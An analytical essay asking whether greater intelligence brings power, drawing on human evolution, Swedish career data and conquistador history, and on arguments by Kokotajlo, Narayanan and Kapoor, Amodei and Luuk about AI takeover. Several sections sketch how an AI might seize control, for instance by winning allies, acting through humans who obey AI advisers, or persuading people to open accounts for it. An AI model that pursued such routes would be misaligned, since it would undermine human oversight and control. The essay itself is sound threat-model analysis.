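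*Homo sapiens* also didn't always come out ahead. Some had reached the eastern Mediterranean more than 100,000 years ago, but Neanderthals were living there tens of thousands of years later. When Bostrom asked why the Neanderthals hadn't flicked humanity's off switch, he was treating them as a less intelligent species that lost to a more intelligent one. But *Homo sapiens* may have replaced them without being much more intelligent. That would weaken the link between intelligence and dominance, but it would also suggest that a rival such as AI might not need to be much more intelligent than humans to replace them.

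### What brain size leaves out

Brains of the same size can differ in how many neurons they have and how those neurons connect. In 2022 Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues seemed to have found a source of such a difference in a gene called TKTL1. The modern human and Neanderthal versions of its protein differ by a single amino acid. In animal embryos and in small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in the lab, the modern version led to more of the cells that produce neurons. Huttner found it "tempting to speculate" that this had improved human thinking, according to *Modern humans generate more brain neurons than Neandertals*, an announcement from his Max Planck institute in Dresden, MPI-CBG.

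However, Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023) pointed out in *Comment on Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex* that some people alive today have the Neanderthal version. Pinson, Maricic and Zeberg (2023) replied in a *Response to Comment* that this was already known, and that their experiments were about the developing brain, so any effect on adults was a separate question.

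Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, looked for an effect in adults by searching the DNA of about 450,000 British volunteers, and found 62 carriers of the old version. Five unrelated carriers had had brain scans, and most of their frontal lobe measurements were within the middle half of the range for 2,145 similar non-carriers. Women can carry one copy of each version, but men have only one copy of the gene, so men with the old version have no modern copy. Of nine such men, four had a degree. Samples this small could easily miss a slight effect, and carrying one Neanderthal gene does not give someone a Neanderthal brain. Still, it now seems unlikely that this gene was what gave modern humans an advantage.

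Defenders of the second species argument have a better reply to Chapman, based on the shape of the brain. The people who lived at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco about 300,000 years ago had modern faces, but their braincases were still long and low. Simon Neubauer and colleagues found in 2018 that the rounded shape of today's skulls developed gradually and was complete only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether the rounder shape improved people's thinking, but if it did, the fully modern brain is much younger than the species, and the delay before farming was tens of thousands of years instead of nearly 300,000.

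### Have brains shrunk since the ice age?

In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues used 985 skulls, from apes that lived about 10 million years ago to recent humans, to date changes in the trend in brain size. Brains grew quickly from about 2.1 million years ago and began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago. The researchers suggested that people no longer needed such large brains once they could rely on specialists and stored knowledge, and compared them with ants, some of which have smaller brains in more complex societies.

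In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) objected that more than half of the skulls came from the last 100 years and only 23 from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that mattered most. When they averaged the skulls by century, the decline disappeared. They concluded that human brains had been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years.

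DeSilva and colleagues replied that this method lets one odd skull from a thinly sampled century count as much as hundreds from another. They instead compared skulls from before the end of the ice age, which averaged 1,458 cc, with recent ones, which averaged about 1,304 cc in their data and 1,349 cc in a separate collection of 5,288. Smaller bodies seem to explain only a little of the difference. This is fairly good evidence that brains shrank, but 23 skulls are too few to show when. In Live Science's *If humans are getting smarter, why are our brains shrinking?*, Villmoare still sees no meaningful change, while the anthropologist John Hawks says that brains shrank in some populations and have grown again in industrial countries over the last 150 years.

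Henrich told Patel that people have "been getting dumber", which goes further than the evidence. He gave the correlation between brain size and IQ as only 0.24, and DeSilva and colleagues put the shrinkage at about one standard deviation of brain volume. If the correlation is causal and holds over thousands of years, both of which are doubtful, the expected loss is 0.24 × 15, or less than 4 IQ points. Einstein's brain, at roughly 1,291 cc, was much smaller than the ice-age average.

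Chapman's objection hardly depends on who is right. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* points out that bigger brains did not cause the improvement in technology over the last 10,000 years.

Intelligence could have risen without brains getting bigger. Researchers in David Reich's laboratory at Harvard studied ancient DNA, mainly from Europe, and reported that natural selection over the last 10,000 years had favoured gene variants now associated with more years of education. Henrich warned against reading this as selection for intelligence. There were no schools 8,000 years ago, and people may do well at school partly because they can sit still and persevere. Farming and cities also arose in the Americas and China, so a genetic change in Europe could not be the general explanation.

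Scores on intelligence tests have risen. According to Henrich, the average person of 1900 would score about 70 by today's standards, where 100 is average. The rise was far too fast for genetic evolution to explain, and better schooling and health probably explain much of it. If so, it was mostly a result of society's growing power.

### Hunters of giant animals

Chapman exaggerates in claiming that early humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Early humans had fire and spears, and even Neanderthals hunted straight-tusked elephants, which could weigh over ten tonnes. At Neumark-Nord in Germany, researchers have found the butchered remains of about 70 of these animals from around 125,000 years ago.

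Large animals also began to disappear on one continent after another. Australia lost most of its giant marsupials more than 40,000 years ago, some time after people arrived. The Americas lost mammoths, ground sloths and dozens of other large mammals, mostly between about 15,000 and 11,000 years ago. Of 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed over a tonne 50,000 years ago, only 11 survive, according to a 2024 review by Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues. They blame humans because the losses followed the spread of people much more closely than changes in climate, and because the same animals had survived earlier warm periods.

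Other researchers still think climate was a major cause of the extinctions, especially in the north. Mathew Stewart and colleagues found in 2021 that the numbers of large animals in North America had changed with temperature, not with the size of the human population. Archaeologists there have also found fewer than twenty sites with convincing evidence that people killed the animals that died out. Humans are much more clearly responsible in New Zealand. Its moa, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kg, died out within about two centuries of the first Polynesian settlement, while the climate changed little. There were probably only a few thousand people there at the time. Most researchers now accept that humans played some part in many of the extinctions, but they disagree about how large a part, particularly in North America and northern Eurasia.

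A small number of people could do this because large animals breed slowly. If a mammoth population could grow by at most 3% a year and hunters killed 5%, it would shrink by 2% a year and fall to a hundredth of its original size in about 230 years. The hunters might never have noticed the decline, let alone intended it, so the extinctions are better evidence of human impact than of control. Nearly all of the extinctions also happened in the last 50,000 years, which leaves most of the delay unexplained. And the hunters used weapons and techniques learned from others, so their success doesn't show what individual intelligence could do alone.

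### How a constant cause can act late

A delay of 300,000 years is short in evolutionary terms. Brains took about two million years to grow from roughly 450 cc to their ice-age size. A necessary cause can also be present for a long time before the others arrive, as when a forest is dry for months before lightning sets it on fire, so the delay does not show that intelligence was unimportant.

An unstable climate may be one reason humans stayed few and weak for so long. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible during the last ice age, because the climate was dry and changed too abruptly, and the air had too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. After the ice age ended, people on several continents took up farming independently within a few thousand years. This is hard to explain by a change in brains, because the same change would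 have had to happen separately in each place.

Larger communities may also have helped humans become more numerous and powerful. *From Pleistocene to Holocene* links the first settled villages of southwest Asia to the theory that brain size limits how many people can hold together as a group. Populations there grew quickly and people began to live permanently in large communities, but their brains were no larger than before. If the theory is right, they must have found other ways to hold a large group together, such as shared rituals and rules.

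The economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in 1993 in which growth speeds up without anyone becoming cleverer. More people have more ideas, and better technology then supports more people. In its simplest form, the growth rate of the population *P* is proportional to its size:

$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = kP$$

The constant *k* includes how inventive each person is. Even though *k* never changes, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so growth is barely noticeable for a very long time and then becomes explosive. Real growth sped up less sharply than in the model, and it has slowed since the 1960s. But the model shows how intelligence could be essential to human power without having increased. A species whose members couldn't improve on one another's ideas would have a *k* of zero, and its growth would never speed up.

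Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the ice age. By 1500, the largest region, made up of Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the population had died out. Five regions is a very small sample, and they differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. But their inhabitants belonged to the same species and ended up with very different amounts of power.

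Intelligence may well explain why humans became dominant and gorillas did not, but it cannot explain why humans are so much more powerful now than 50,000 years ago. The difference is that people are now more numerous and better connected, and have inherited more from earlier generations. The general rule behind the second species argument also doesn't specify how soon dominance would follow. In the human case, about 10,000 generations passed before the first farms.

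## Among people, do the most intelligent hold the power?

People in the same country share a language, a legal system and most of their technology, so comparing them holds culture roughly constant while intelligence varies. If intelligence brings power by itself, the most intelligent people should tend to run companies and governments. Sweden is a good place to check this, because for decades its military tested the intelligence of nearly every man at about age 18, and researchers can link the scores to the men's later careers.

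### Chief executives and politicians

*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) studied 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom headed a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The military had given the men a cognitive test covering reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed them and scored their "non-cognitive ability", which included emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. The median head of a large company (one with assets of more than about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test and higher than 92% in the interview. He was also taller than 74% of them.

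Fewer than one in five of these chief executives of large companies were in the top 5% for cognitive ability. Adams and colleagues calculated how much each trait counted towards becoming a chief executive, and gave the interview score a weight of 58%, the cognitive score 31% and height 12%. By their estimate, an extra centimetre of height helped about as much as an extra 0.9 IQ points.

Men in the top 4% on the cognitive test made up 17% of the heads of large companies, so they were about four times as likely as the average man to hold such a job. But the study's figures imply that there were about 150 of these jobs, so even in the top 4%, only about one man in 2,000 had one.

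Many clever men presumably never wanted to run a company, but about 18,000 men working in management had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company head and had not reached that level. Family ownership is part of the explanation. Founders and heirs who ran their family's firm scored about half a standard deviation lower on the cognitive test than the heads of non-family companies, probably because a family has few candidates to choose from.

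*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests to study more than 200,000 people who stood for local or national office between 1982 and 2010. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, or roughly 10 points on an IQ scale, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above, or roughly 13 points. The average score rose at every step from unsuccessful candidate to councillor, mayor and member of parliament. Family background explains only a little of this, since elected politicians also scored well above their own brothers.

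The table gives average scores for men in several occupations in 2011. Both scales run from 1 to 9, and one point on the cognitive scale is half a standard deviation.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
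| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |

The average doctor scored a point higher than the average member of parliament, yet parliament makes the laws that doctors must follow. So if test scores measure intelligence, Hinton's remark that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones is not true of Swedish public life. The economists had high cognitive scores but lower leadership scores than the people who ran companies and towns. But the leadership score is not a pure measure of personality, because the psychologists saw each man's cognitive result before interviewing him.

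Swedish politicians also need the support of a party. Parties rank the candidates on the ballot, and most newcomers start as poorly paid councillors in their spare time. Of the members of parliament elected in 2010, 72% had previously won a council seat for the same party. So a brilliant person who never joined a party, or who quarrelled with their party's organisers, would have had little chance of being elected.

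Very high intelligence may even make it harder to win followers. In a 2017 study of 379 middle managers, John Antonakis and colleagues found that other people's ratings of the managers' leadership behaviour rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. One explanation is that people struggle to follow the reasoning of someone much cleverer than they are. However, the study did not measure how much power the managers had.

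Income is another rough measure of power, and researchers disagree about how it relates to intelligence at the very top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that among 59,000 Swedish men, average cognitive ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The researchers thought that luck and social background probably mattered a great deal at that level (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

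*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) found no such plateau among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Ability rose most steeply with earnings among the highest earners. But *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an earlier draft on the Finnish data, reported that only 29% of the top 1% of earners were in the highest of nine bands for cognitive ability. Terviö could not explain why the Swedish results differed. In all three countries, the top earners' cognitive ability was on average only about one standard deviation above the middle.

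These studies cover men in rich, peaceful democracies, where the law stops clever people from seizing power, so they provide little evidence about warlords or dictators. Within those limits, they show that intelligence helps people gain power and that very low scorers seldom reach the top, but that most powerful people are not among the most intelligent.

### Do people differ too little to tell?

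Defenders of the second species argument have a good reply, which is that intelligence might predict power only weakly among people because people are so alike in intelligence. Yudkowsky has long argued that a village idiot and Einstein are very close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who is the best player in a professional basketball league, where nearly everyone is very tall, but it would matter enormously in a match between adults and toddlers.

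A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a person's power is the sum of two independent parts, one that depends on intelligence and one that depends on everything else, such as money, family and luck. Let *r* be the correlation between intelligence and power. If one of two rivals is *d* standard deviations more intelligent than the other, the chance that he or she is also more powerful is

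$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If *r* is 0.3, a rival who is one standard deviation more intelligent comes out ahead only 59% of the time. This rises to only 67% with a gap of two standard deviations, but to 99% with a gap of ten. A weak correlation among people is therefore compatible with near-certain victory for a far more intelligent rival, so the Swedish results don't refute the argument.

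They don't support it much either, because the model assumes the pattern continues in a straight line far beyond the human range. The income studies have conflicting results even for the top 1% of earners.

The model also assumes that neither rival starts with an advantage in other factors, such as money and allies. If the more intelligent rival starts three standard deviations behind in those factors, even a lead of ten standard deviations in intelligence gives it only about a 54% chance of coming out ahead. An AI with no property, legal rights or body might start far behind.

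The reply also attributes all of the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees to intelligence and leaves out accumulated culture. It gives a reason not to generalise from Swedish executives to superintelligence, but the argument then depends again on the comparison between species.

### Three small conquests

Few people gain power alone, so we can also ask why some groups conquer others. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) described three cases from the early 1500s in which small European forces defeated much larger states. He was responding to the idea that an AI could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined.

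Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. The emperor, Moctezuma, let Cortés into the city, and Cortés took him hostage and tried to rule through him. Cortés then had to leave to fight a Spanish force twice the size of his own, which the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. By the time he returned, the city was in revolt, and the Spaniards fled with heavy losses. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. In May 1521 Cortés began a final siege with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and the city fell that August.

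Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had recently struck it, and two brothers had fought a civil war for the throne. Pizarro invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and captured him. The Spaniards later killed Atahualpa and ruled through Incas they put on the throne. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital. Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

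The third conqueror was Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out for the Indian Ocean in 1506 to help Portugal control trade there. He usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his opponents had more cannons. By 1513 he had taken important ports, including Goa and Malacca. But he failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and never closed that trade route, so Kokotajlo is too generous in saying that he completed the plan.

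Kokotajlo thinks better technology was necessary for these victories but not enough to explain them. The invaders had steel swords, armour and guns, and the Portuguese had better ships. But the guns were very slow to reload, and many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico.

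His explanation is that the invaders also had "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which they got from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Portuguese had spent most of a century attacking ports and building forts along the African coast. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with people from across the ocean. Such experience has little to do with superior intelligence in the ordinary sense. Pizarro could not read, and there is no good reason to think that the Spaniards were born cleverer than the people they defeated.

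### Disease and allies

When the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, republished Kokotajlo's post, a reader named Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main reason the conquistadors won. He relied on popular histories by Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond. The peoples of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and several other European diseases. An epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which helped start the civil war.

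Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had no such help. He also argued that if a small force takes over a region that had 10,000 times its resources, and disease destroyed 90% of those resources, the force has still overcome a region with 1,000 times its resources. Barnett answered that a state that loses that many people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its commanders are dead, many survivors are too sick to work or fight, and nobody understands what is happening.

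The timing gives each of them some support. Cortés had already taken Moctezuma hostage and allied with Tlaxcala before smallpox reached the Aztecs. But the Aztecs then drove him out, and he captured their capital only after the epidemic. Kokotajlo added a caveat to his post saying that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three history books. He seems to have been too confident in withdrawing it, at least for Peru. In tropical Africa, by contrast, malaria killed Europeans, and they conquered little of the interior until the nineteenth century.

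Historians have also disputed the story that a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire. Matthew Restall argued in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that local peoples had their own reasons to fight and did most of the fighting. The people of Tlaxcala could reasonably have thought they were using the Spaniards to defeat an old enemy. Taking a ruler hostage was a routine Spanish method rather than a brilliant idea of Cortés's. The victors wrote most of the famous accounts, and as Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, they recast the conquest as a just war and belittled the native population.

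In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo gave local allies a larger role. He said they made up 98% of Cortés's army, and described conquest as mainly "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A small force wins one fight and gains allies, who help it win the next. People also tend to back whichever leader they expect others to back, so early victories can have effects far out of proportion to their size.

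Three successes are little evidence of how often such an attempt works. Kokotajlo wrote in his post that the conquistadors had few failures, but in the talk he mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Cortés and Pizarro nearly died too. The winners also didn't keep their power for long. The Spanish crown soon removed Cortés as governor of Mexico, rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and the king of Portugal replaced Albuquerque. Lasting power went to the governments that could keep sending ships, soldiers and officials.

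Like the modern humans who replaced the Neanderthals, the conquistadors had no clear advantage in intelligence, but this doesn't make AI look any safer. Kokotajlo concluded that an AI with only a modest advantage might be able to take over, and added that his case would be stronger if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning either.

### One modern human in the stone age

A thought experiment of Ngo's points the other way. He imagines a modern human in the stone age who could not take over the world despite having modern knowledge. Even if this person knew how to make steel, guns and antibiotics, making steel would require ore, charcoal, a furnace and many days of work by people who would otherwise be hunting. The visitor would not speak their language and would have no way to pay them. A few of them with spears could quickly kill a visitor they disliked.

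So knowledge doesn't give someone power unless other people will act on it. But the thought experiment doesn't test superior intelligence, because the visitor's brain is no better than anyone else's. A defender of the argument could also say that the visitor should do as Cortés did and start by helping one band against its neighbours. This might work on a small scale, but one lifetime is probably too short to build an industrial economy from nothing, whereas an AI would not grow old and could copy itself.

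The visitor also has far less to take over than Cortés had, because the stone age had no empire, and no emperor whose capture would bring control of a treasury and an army. The Aztecs and Incas had capitals, rulers whom people obeyed and systems for collecting tribute, and the Spaniards left much of this in place and put themselves at the top. They did much worse against peoples with no central ruler, such as the Mapuche of southern Chile, who kept their independence until the late nineteenth century.

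A modern AI's position would be closer to Cortés's than to the visitor's. It would not have to invent factories, banks or armies, because these already exist and mostly receive their instructions through computers. It would still need people to carry out its plans, at least until machines could do all the physical work. Kokotajlo suggests that the fight might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, rather than between humans and robots. The people with advisers might win, and the advisers might gradually become the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down those who don't.

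## How much control can extra intelligence buy?

An AI that tried to do what Cortés did would have to turn its abilities into command over people, money and machines. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can prevent this however capable AI becomes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they split intelligence into capability, which is how well a system can do various tasks, and power, which is its ability to modify its environment. They argue that AI's effects depend on its power.

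They point out that people today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, yet can change the planet's climate. In a sense, they argue, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before modern technology. But they define power to include accidental effects like this one as well as deliberate control.

Narayanan and Kapoor think humans could lose control of AI in two steps. Capable systems would gain power, and powerful systems would then escape control. People who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to give AI goals that would make its power harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step with methods that engineers already use. A company can give each system only the access it needs for its task, check its work, and install automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading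 when a stock market falls too fast. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they added that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. For example, an AI can't get a bank account by becoming better at physics, though it might persuade someone to open one for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, objects that this comparison makes their claim true by definition, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. Its example is chess. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, and he argued until at least 2017 that they could beat the best computer playing alone.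 According to the reply, the human partners had stopped being useful by about 2013.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the human in such a team should now defer to the machine, but they attribute this to the machine's speed, which they think matters in few other tasks. The reply's counterexample is predicting a protein's shape. People had got stuck at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold, an AI from Google DeepMind, reached about 90%, and quick reactions played no part in that improvement.

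Counting humans and AI as one side is also a problem because people can add an AI's abilities to their own only if the AI works for them. If it is misaligned, they have to compete against it with whatever other AI they can still trust. So the comparison is reassuring only to someone who already expects AI to stay obedient.

The 2026 reply also argues that technology came from intelligence. This is a fair point, although the history of the kayak suggests that it took many minds over many generations. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Henrich, has argued that the most powerful people are not the smartest. The reply responds that powerful people can hire smart ones, as governments hire physicists. That is true, but the physicists then work towards the government's goals.

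Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are fairly easy to test. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that much of the error in such tasks comes from chance, and that skilled people have already removed most of the rest. Scott Alexander replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that such limits exist, but that there is no reason for them to fall at the human level. He suggests that people in 1980 would have thought no one could forecast better than professional pundits. Researchers later found "superforecasters" who did better, and teams of them did better still.

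Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they never meant a fixed limit, because better data and tools, including AI, help human forecasters too. The Forecasting Research Institute, quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, put AI about 20% behind superforecasters and projected that it would catch up by mid-2027.

### When being smarter stops helping

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks people should ask how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence", borrowing a term from economics. A marginal return is the extra output from a little more of one input while the others stay the same. For example, an air force with more pilots than planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in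 most fields, and asks what they would run short of.

Time would limit what a superintelligence could do, because many processes in the outside world can't be hurried. Cells take days to grow, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligence might do little better until somebody built a bigger accelerator.

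Chaotic systems, such as the weather or three bodies orbiting one another, are also impossible for anyone to predict far ahead, because small errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. But this limits prediction more than control. A pilot can keep a plane level by correcting for each gust, without knowing when the next one will come.

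Amodei's fourth limit is people, whose laws, habits and official procedures slow many useful changes. He gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of technologies that worked but spread less than they could have. The last limit is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer needs a certain minimum of energy to erase each bit of information.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around these limits over time, except for physical law. Scientists might invent a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment, or design the bigger accelerator. He thinks powerful AI could increase the rate of the most important discoveries in biology at least tenfold. One of his reasons is the history of CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. Researchers had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see how they could use it.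 The delay apparently came from a shortage of ideas, not experiments. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agreed with much of the essay, but considered human and institutional limits more restrictive than Amodei did, and so expected slower progress.

These limits offer less protection from AI than they might seem to. Amodei acknowledges that the human ones restrain only an AI that respects them. Most of the others slow humans and AI equally. A cell culture that takes a week to grow takes a week for everyone, so whoever chose the right experiment still gets the answer first. The limits might therefore delay an AI's dominance without preventing it. The delay would still be useful, because humans could use it to notice the danger and respond. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about risks, Amodei wrote that AI of the same level "raises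 civilizational concerns", so he did not conclude that the limits make AI safe.

### Can a number be put on it?

Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tried to calculate how much intelligence speeds up discovery. Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu in Estonia, first represents an agent's effect on the world as a sum:

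$$IKC + KC + C$$

*I* is intelligence, *K* is relevant knowledge and *C* is control, here meaning the actions the agent has the permission and the means to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. If *C* is zero, the sum is zero, however intelligent the agent is. If *K* and *C* are both 1, raising *I* from 0 to 1 increases the total only from 2 to 3. Luuk offers the formula as a way to keep track of different routes to influence, not as a measured law, so the small share it gives to intelligence is an assumption.

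His main model is about testing ideas. A searcher faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* are productive. With probability β (beta), which stands for intelligence, the searcher picks the best one. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. The chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive, so *r* is 0.1. A searcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, or about once in five tests. With a β of 0.9, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. Every test takes the same time, so the second searcher makes discoveries 0.91 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.8, times as fast. The advantage depends on how rare good ideas are:

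| Share of productive hypotheses (*r*) | Success rate, β = 0.1 | Success rate, β = 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.901 | 8.3 |
| Almost 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

The speed-up from extra intelligence can never exceed the ratio of the two values of β, 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. It approaches this limit when almost no ideas work, and there is no speed-up when every idea works.

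Luuk then simulated a harder search, with 900 duds and 100 real hypotheses, some of which a searcher could test only after confirming others. Each searcher began with a tenth of the real hypotheses confirmed. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital domain and 100 in the physical one. In some runs, ten important steps also needed official approval, which made them 20 times slower in the digital domain and five times slower in the physical one. The table gives the average time to finish over 100 runs, with β at 0.1 for the ordinary searcher and 0.9 for the superintelligent one.

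| Domain | Ordinary | Superintelligent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Intelligence gave about the same proportional advantage in both domains, but physical tests were so slow that the superintelligent searcher took almost eleven times as long in the physical domain as an ordinary searcher took in the digital one. Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest for purely digital routes to power, such as moving money or breaking into networks, where an AI might test ideas very quickly. He therefore recommends making critical actions depend on something physical, such as a key or the presence of several people.

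He also concludes that approvals hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately, since they cut the digital speed-up from 8.6 to 2.8. This is slightly misleading, because approvals added less time for the superintelligent searcher (about 41 units) than for the ordinary one (about 56). The slowdown was proportionally larger for the superintelligent searcher only because it took so little time without approvals. Even with them, it finished sooner than an ordinary searcher that didn't need approvals.

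The ceiling of nine comes from the model's assumptions. Because β is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so a mind of unlimited intelligence would be at most 1.1 times as fast as one with a β of 0.9. The ceiling also depends on setting the ordinary searcher's β at 0.1. Luuk also tried 0.009, which raises the ceiling to 100. Nobody has measured where human scientists would fall on this scale.

Another assumption is that intelligence never makes testing faster. If the better searcher in the earlier example also found a way to run each test in a tenth of the time, it would be 48 times as fast instead of 4.8. A single experiment that settled ten questions could have a similar effect. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this out, but he argues that scientists would first have to test the new method at the old, slow speed. But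 they would have to do this only once. If proving a new method took as long as 100 old tests, and each later test took a tenth of the old time, the time saved would make up for the time spent proving the method after about 111 later tests.

The simulated searchers also end up with roughly the same discoveries, whatever their intelligence. The more intelligent ones make discoveries sooner, but never one that the other side could not have reached by working through the list. People who expect a superintelligence to win usually imagine it having ideas that its opponents could not reach at all.

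### Chess and chicken

The value of a head start or a better idea depends on the kind of contest. In chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, both sides have to move, and skill decides nearly everything. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that real power struggles are similar, and that to win them an AI would only need to make slightly better decisions than people, consistently. It uses *Dota 2*, a team video game, to illustrate how advantages multiply. It estimates that a team's odds of winning triple for every 1,500 rating points one of its players gains. In an otherwise even match, a top player about 12,000 points above average would therefore raise their team's odds of winning to 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

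Small advantages can also add up over many contests. A side with a 55% chance of winning each contest has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 of them, and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. But this works only if the contests are independent, matter equally and keep coming. If one early defeat is enough to get an AI switched off, a 55% chance of winning each contest gives it little protection. Being good at a contest also brings power only over what is at stake in it. A commenter on *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* noted that anyone can already play superhuman chess by copying a computer's moves, but would gain hardly any power by doing so.

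Many conflicts are less like chess than like the Hawk–Dove game, Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 model of animals that compete for a prize and may hurt each other. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* used it to argue that the better reasoner doesn't always win. With a prize worth 2 points and an injury that costs 8, the average payoffs are as follows, with the first player's score listed first:

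| | Second player fights | Second player backs down |
|---|---|---|
| **First player fights** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **First player backs down** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both players fight, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 8, an average loss of 3. Suppose the first player is a brilliant reasoner and the second is a simple machine that can only fight. The reasoner can work out that backing down is better because it loses nothing, so it backs down and the machine takes the prize. More intelligence would not help the reasoner, because it has already found the best move available.

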